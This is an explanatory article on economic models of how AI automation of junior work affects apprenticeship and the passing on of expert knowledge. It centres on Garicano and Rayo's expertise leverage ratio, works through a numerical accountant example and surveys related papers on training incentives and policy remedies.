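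All three models let the expert control the pace of teaching, which is most realistic for skills that people can't learn from a book. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) points out that passing on such skills takes the expert's own time. This supports the assumption that the expert controls the pace, but not the assumption that teaching is free. However, Fudenberg and Rayo found that adding a cost of teaching leaves their main results much the same.

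In a large firm, the expert who teaches a novice is often an employee and doesn't own what the novice produces. *Incentivizing Knowledge Transfers* (2025) treats the firm and the expert as separate parties, so the firm has to give the expert a reason to teach. In one version, the expert retires when the novice takes over, and the firm must pay to fill any gaps in what the novice knows.

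## From apprenticeship to AI

In Garicano and Rayo's 2017 model, even a beginner does work that is worth something to the expert. In 2025, Garicano considered what happens when AI can do that work in *The AI Becker problem*, an essay on his blog, Silicon Continent. His "AI-Becker problem" adds to Becker's worry about rivals the worry that a beginner no longer produces anything of value. One of his examples is a law firm that bills clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate to review contracts. That income covers the associate's salary and gives the firm a reason to keep teaching. If software reviews the contracts in minutes, the firm loses the income but still has to bear the cost of the teaching.

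The essay refers readers to the 2017 article for why apprenticeships are long and badly paid. It doesn't mention a joint paper on AI, so Garicano probably wrote the essay before that paper. It also describes a "supervision threshold", the level of skill people need before they can correct AI's work instead of competing with it. Garicano credits this idea to separate research with Jin Li and Yanhui Wu.

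CEPR issued *Training in the Age of AI* in September 2025. In it, Garicano and Rayo add an automation threshold to their theory. A novice whose knowledge is below this threshold adds nothing to what AI can do alone, so a novice must now know more before the expert gains anything from the novice's work. Garicano and Rayo also assume that AI can make a fully trained person more productive, which means that novices have more to learn and will give up more to learn it.

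### The expertise leverage ratio

Whether training is still profitable depends on what Garicano and Rayo call the expertise leverage ratio, *L* = *H*/*a*, where *H* is a graduate's output with AI and *a* is the output of a novice who knows just enough to beat AI. They prove that if *L* is above Euler's number *e*, about 2.72, an apprenticeship is at least as profitable as it was before AI, and its length is fixed. If *L* is below *e*, training gets shorter because the expert has less knowledge left to sell, and further advances in AI may lead experts to stop training anyone.

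Adding a floor to the simplified version of the 2017 model gives the same threshold. This is only a sketch of the reasoning and leaves out much of the full theory. With full output at *H* instead of 1, the limit on what the novice can produce at time *t* of a *T*-year apprenticeship becomes

*X*(*t*) ≤ *H* e^(−*r*(*T*−*t*)),

so the novice starts with an output of *H* e^(−*rT*). If that were below *a*, the first years would earn the expert nothing, so the expert chooses a *T* that keeps it at *a* or above. This means that *T* can be at most ln(*L*)/*r*. Without a floor, the expert would choose 1/*r*. Training therefore lasts 1/*r* if *L* is at least *e*, and ln(*L*)/*r* if it is lower.

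Suppose a fully trained accountant produced $100,000 of work a year before AI and produces $200,000 with it, and *r* is 5 percent. The table shows what happens as the floor rises.

| Output of a novice just able to beat AI | *L* | Length of training | Novice's starting output | Value to expert | Value to novice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | – | 20 years | $37,000 | $0.74 million | $0.74 million |
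| $50,000 | 4 | 20 years | $74,000 | $1.47 million | $1.47 million |
| $100,000 | 2 | 13.9 years | $100,000 | $1.39 million | $2.00 million |
| $167,000 | 1.2 | 3.6 years | $167,000 | $0.61 million | $3.33 million |

A floor below about $74,000 makes no difference, because the expert would have taught the novice that much on the first day anyway. Above that level, every advance in what AI can do alone forces the expert to give away more knowledge at the start.

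Training can continue even when the ratio is below *e*. When *L* is 2, the expert in this example still earns nearly twice as much as before AI, because the ceiling has doubled. The expert becomes worse off only when *L* falls below about 1.26. If the ceiling had not risen, any ratio below *e* would have reduced the expert's profit. A ratio above *e* therefore guarantees that the expert is no worse off, but below *e* the result depends on how much more productive AI has made the graduate.

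Shorter training is good for the novices who get it. But experts may stop offering it, especially if novices are expensive to take on, as Garicano noted in *AI and the Future of Talent* (2025), his slides for a conference in Hong Kong. If each novice costs the accountant $650,000 in supervision and mistakes over the whole apprenticeship, the accountant would have accepted one before AI but would refuse when *L* is 1.2. The novice would then lose training worth $3.3 million, and would have no money to pay the accountant to accept.

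The sketch counts everything the novice produces as a gain to the expert, including work that AI could have done alone. It also assumes that AI stays the same throughout the training. If the graduate's output grew by 5 percent a year and the floor by 10 percent, a ratio of 4 would fall below *e* in about eight years, before a 20-year apprenticeship was half over.

It is somewhat unclear what the ratio should measure. The CEPR abstract defines it as above, but the version on Kellogg's website defines it as the graduate's output with AI divided by AI's output alone. The two definitions agree if a novice who has only just passed the threshold produces about as much as AI does, but they can differ if passing it brings a sudden gain. Suppose AI alone produces $50,000 of work, the least skilled person who can correct its mistakes raises that to $70,000, and a graduate produces $160,000. The ratio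 is then 3.2 by Kellogg's definition, which is above *e*, but 2.3 by CEPR's, which is below it.

The threshold follows from the model's assumptions, and no one has yet estimated the ratio for a real profession. Garicano said so in an interview with Epoch AI, a research organization, and invited others to estimate it. One of the interviewers, Anson Ho, objected that an estimate made three years earlier would already be out of date, and Garicano agreed. He also cited a study of about 62 million workers, in which firms hired fewer juniors in the occupations most exposed to AI while senior employment grew. A rising floor would produce this pattern, but hiring figures don't show how far the floor is from the ceiling.

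Other evidence seems to point the opposite way. Garicano's slides describe a software company where an AI assistant raised the productivity of novice customer support agents by 34 percent. He attributes the difference to whether AI works alone or only advises a person. In the joint model's terms, an assistant that still needs the novice doesn't create a floor, although a later version might.

Ho also asked about tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI. The model assumes AI takes over beginners' work before experts' work. Garicano conceded that if AI did the difficult tasks and anyone could correct the rest, "this would be a different world", and firms might have to train people by having them review AI's output.

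### Rayo's own view

Rayo's fullest public comments on AI are in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?*, published on 1 April 2026. He said that AI now does much of novices' menial work almost for free, so "the currency that apprentices are using to buy knowledge is vanishing."

Rayo used the example of a law firm to explain why the result could go either way. Associates with less paperwork can start advanced work sooner and bill more for it. But they also finish their training sooner, which leaves the partners fewer years to profit from them. AI also makes highly trained associates more productive and gives them more to learn. He called this a race between the floor and the ceiling, and did not predict which would win.

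If the gap closes across the whole workforce, he fears that "instead of accumulating knowledge as a society, we start losing knowledge." Machines would then do whatever they could without advanced human knowledge. This would be most harmful if experts could still improve on AI's work, but not by enough to pay for training their successors. If AI could do everything an expert does, losing that knowledge would at least not reduce production.

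In Rayo's hopeful case, the ceiling rises faster than the floor. Novices spend more of their time on advanced work, fully trained people keep becoming more productive, and each generation still has a reason to teach the next.

Kellogg Insight describes several ways to preserve apprenticeships if the gap narrows. One is to require novices to repay the business by working at lower pay for a long period after training. This is expensive for the novice and relies on a promise that is unenforceable in the apprenticeship models. Garicano told Epoch AI that contracts in which a firm buys a share of someone's future earnings have a similar weakness, because someone who has sold part of their earnings has less reason to work. The only exception he could think of was professional sport, where a football club that trains a player can collect a fee when another club signs the player.

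Governments could instead pay for training through grants or loans, at a cost to the public. In his essay, Garicano cites Singapore, which refunds up to 90 percent of wage costs to firms that provide certified training.

Rayo put more emphasis on education. He thinks schools and universities should teach general principles from different disciplines, because these help people direct AI and judge its output. Students could then start their first job able to add something to what AI does alone. In the sketch, this would save the expert the cost of the earliest lessons.

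This helps the expert only up to a point. In the example of the accountant with a floor of $100,000 and a ceiling of $200,000, a student who arrived able to produce $160,000 would need only about four and a half years of training, and the accountant's profit would fall from $1.39 million to about $0.71 million. The student would benefit unless the lower profit made the accountant unwilling to teach the rest. It is also unclear how much of an expert's skill a university can teach. Rayo offered no evidence that general principles can replace what people learn on the job.

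### Other accounts of the same problem

Garicano and Rayo study one expert and one novice. Enrique Ide, an economist at IESE Business School in Spain, models a whole economy in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*. He finds that automation can slow growth without reducing the number of entry-level jobs. In his model, novices become as skilled as the expert they work with. Suppose the best expert has a skill of 100 and employs four novices. AI then does half of the novices' work, so this expert keeps only two. The other two find jobs with an expert whose skill is 60, who couldn't afford to hire before. All four are still employed, but the average skill of the next generation is 80 instead of 100.

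The opposite can happen if AI also saves experts enough time for the best of them to take on more projects, and more novices with them. Ide thinks the early evidence fits the harmful case better, but nobody has yet tracked where the affected workers went, and he relies partly on anecdotes about graduates joining smaller firms. If he is right, statistics on entry-level employment could miss much of the damage.

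In *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*, a University of Chicago working paper, Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026) argue that the problem is one of coordination among many firms and workers. In their model, people learn skills by doing tasks, and those skills are useful throughout an industry. A firm that automates those tasks ignores the effect on the skills that other firms will later need. One worker's offer to accept lower pay is too small to change the firm's decision.

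When there is enough to learn on the job, the same technology can lead to either of two stable outcomes. In one, firms leave many tasks to workers, who become skilled managers and use AI to create more tasks for beginners. Cheaper AI then makes people better off. In the other, firms automate so much that few people learn, and cheaper AI makes the problem worse. Afrouzi and colleagues call the extreme case, where learning stops altogether, a "human-capital trap". Firms earn about the same profits in both outcomes, so workers bear nearly all the loss from the worse one.

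This would make the expertise leverage ratio a less reliable guide, since two economies with the same technology could have very different amounts of training. It also leads to different policy advice. A general tax on AI could backfire by discouraging managers from using it to create new tasks, so Afrouzi and colleagues recommend taxing the profits from automating existing tasks and subsidizing the creation of new ones at the same rate.

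In *Immiserizing Automation*, Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026) assume that workers can borrow freely and that markets work perfectly, with no failure of contracts or coordination. They still find that automating junior tasks lowers long-run output if the technology is only just good enough for firms to adopt. This happens because automation lowers pay at the start of a career and raises it later, and people care about when they are paid.

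In one version of their model, juniors earn $40,000 a year and seniors earn $60,000. A machine that does junior work for 10 percent less pushes junior pay down to $36,000 and senior pay up to about $64,400. Total career pay rises slightly. But for a young worker who values a dollar earned in the second half of a career at 50 cents today, the value of one junior year plus one senior year falls from $70,000 to about $68,200. Some people then choose work that requires no experience, although they would have produced more in the career they gave up. If the technology is good enough, its direct benefits outweigh this loss. Preventing the loss would always hurt someone, such as people who are already senior when the machines arrive and get the higher pay immediately.

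Asriyan and colleagues also used US Census data to estimate how far robots and software could take over junior and senior jobs in each industry. They found that employment fell more in industries where junior jobs were more exposed than senior ones. This supports their explanation, but the data are not about generative AI. An industry where experts had stopped training novices might shrink in the same way, so the finding can't distinguish between these theories.

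The main issue in Zhang's *The Broken Job Ladder* (2026) is whether novices can pay for training by accepting lower wages. Zhang finds that most of the career ladder survives AI if those wages can fall far enough. As fewer people are trained, experts become scarce and their pay rises, which makes beginners willing to work for less. Garicano and Rayo take the value of a graduate, *H*, as given, but a similar shortage could raise it and bring some apprenticeships back.

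In Zhang's model, problems begin when entry-level pay can't fall any further. Suppose graduates would accept $20,000 a year for the sake of their later careers but need $35,000 to live on. The firm must pay the other $15,000, knowing that a rival may hire them once they are trained. Managers who care mostly about this year's results are even less likely to pay it. In Garicano and Rayo's 2017 model, a minimum wage helps novices only if experts still earn enough to keep teaching, and AI makes that condition harder to meet.

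Zhang's preferred remedy, like Rayo's, involves universities, but it relies on supervised practice. A university would enroll graduates in a residency and have them do routine work for sponsoring firms. It would charge the firms for the work and the graduates for tuition, which they could pay with student loans. Zhang argues that a university could also certify what the graduates had learned, whereas a simple subsidy for hiring juniors might pay firms that taught them nothing. But the residency would need expert supervisors, who may become more expensive if AI raises the value of their time elsewhere.
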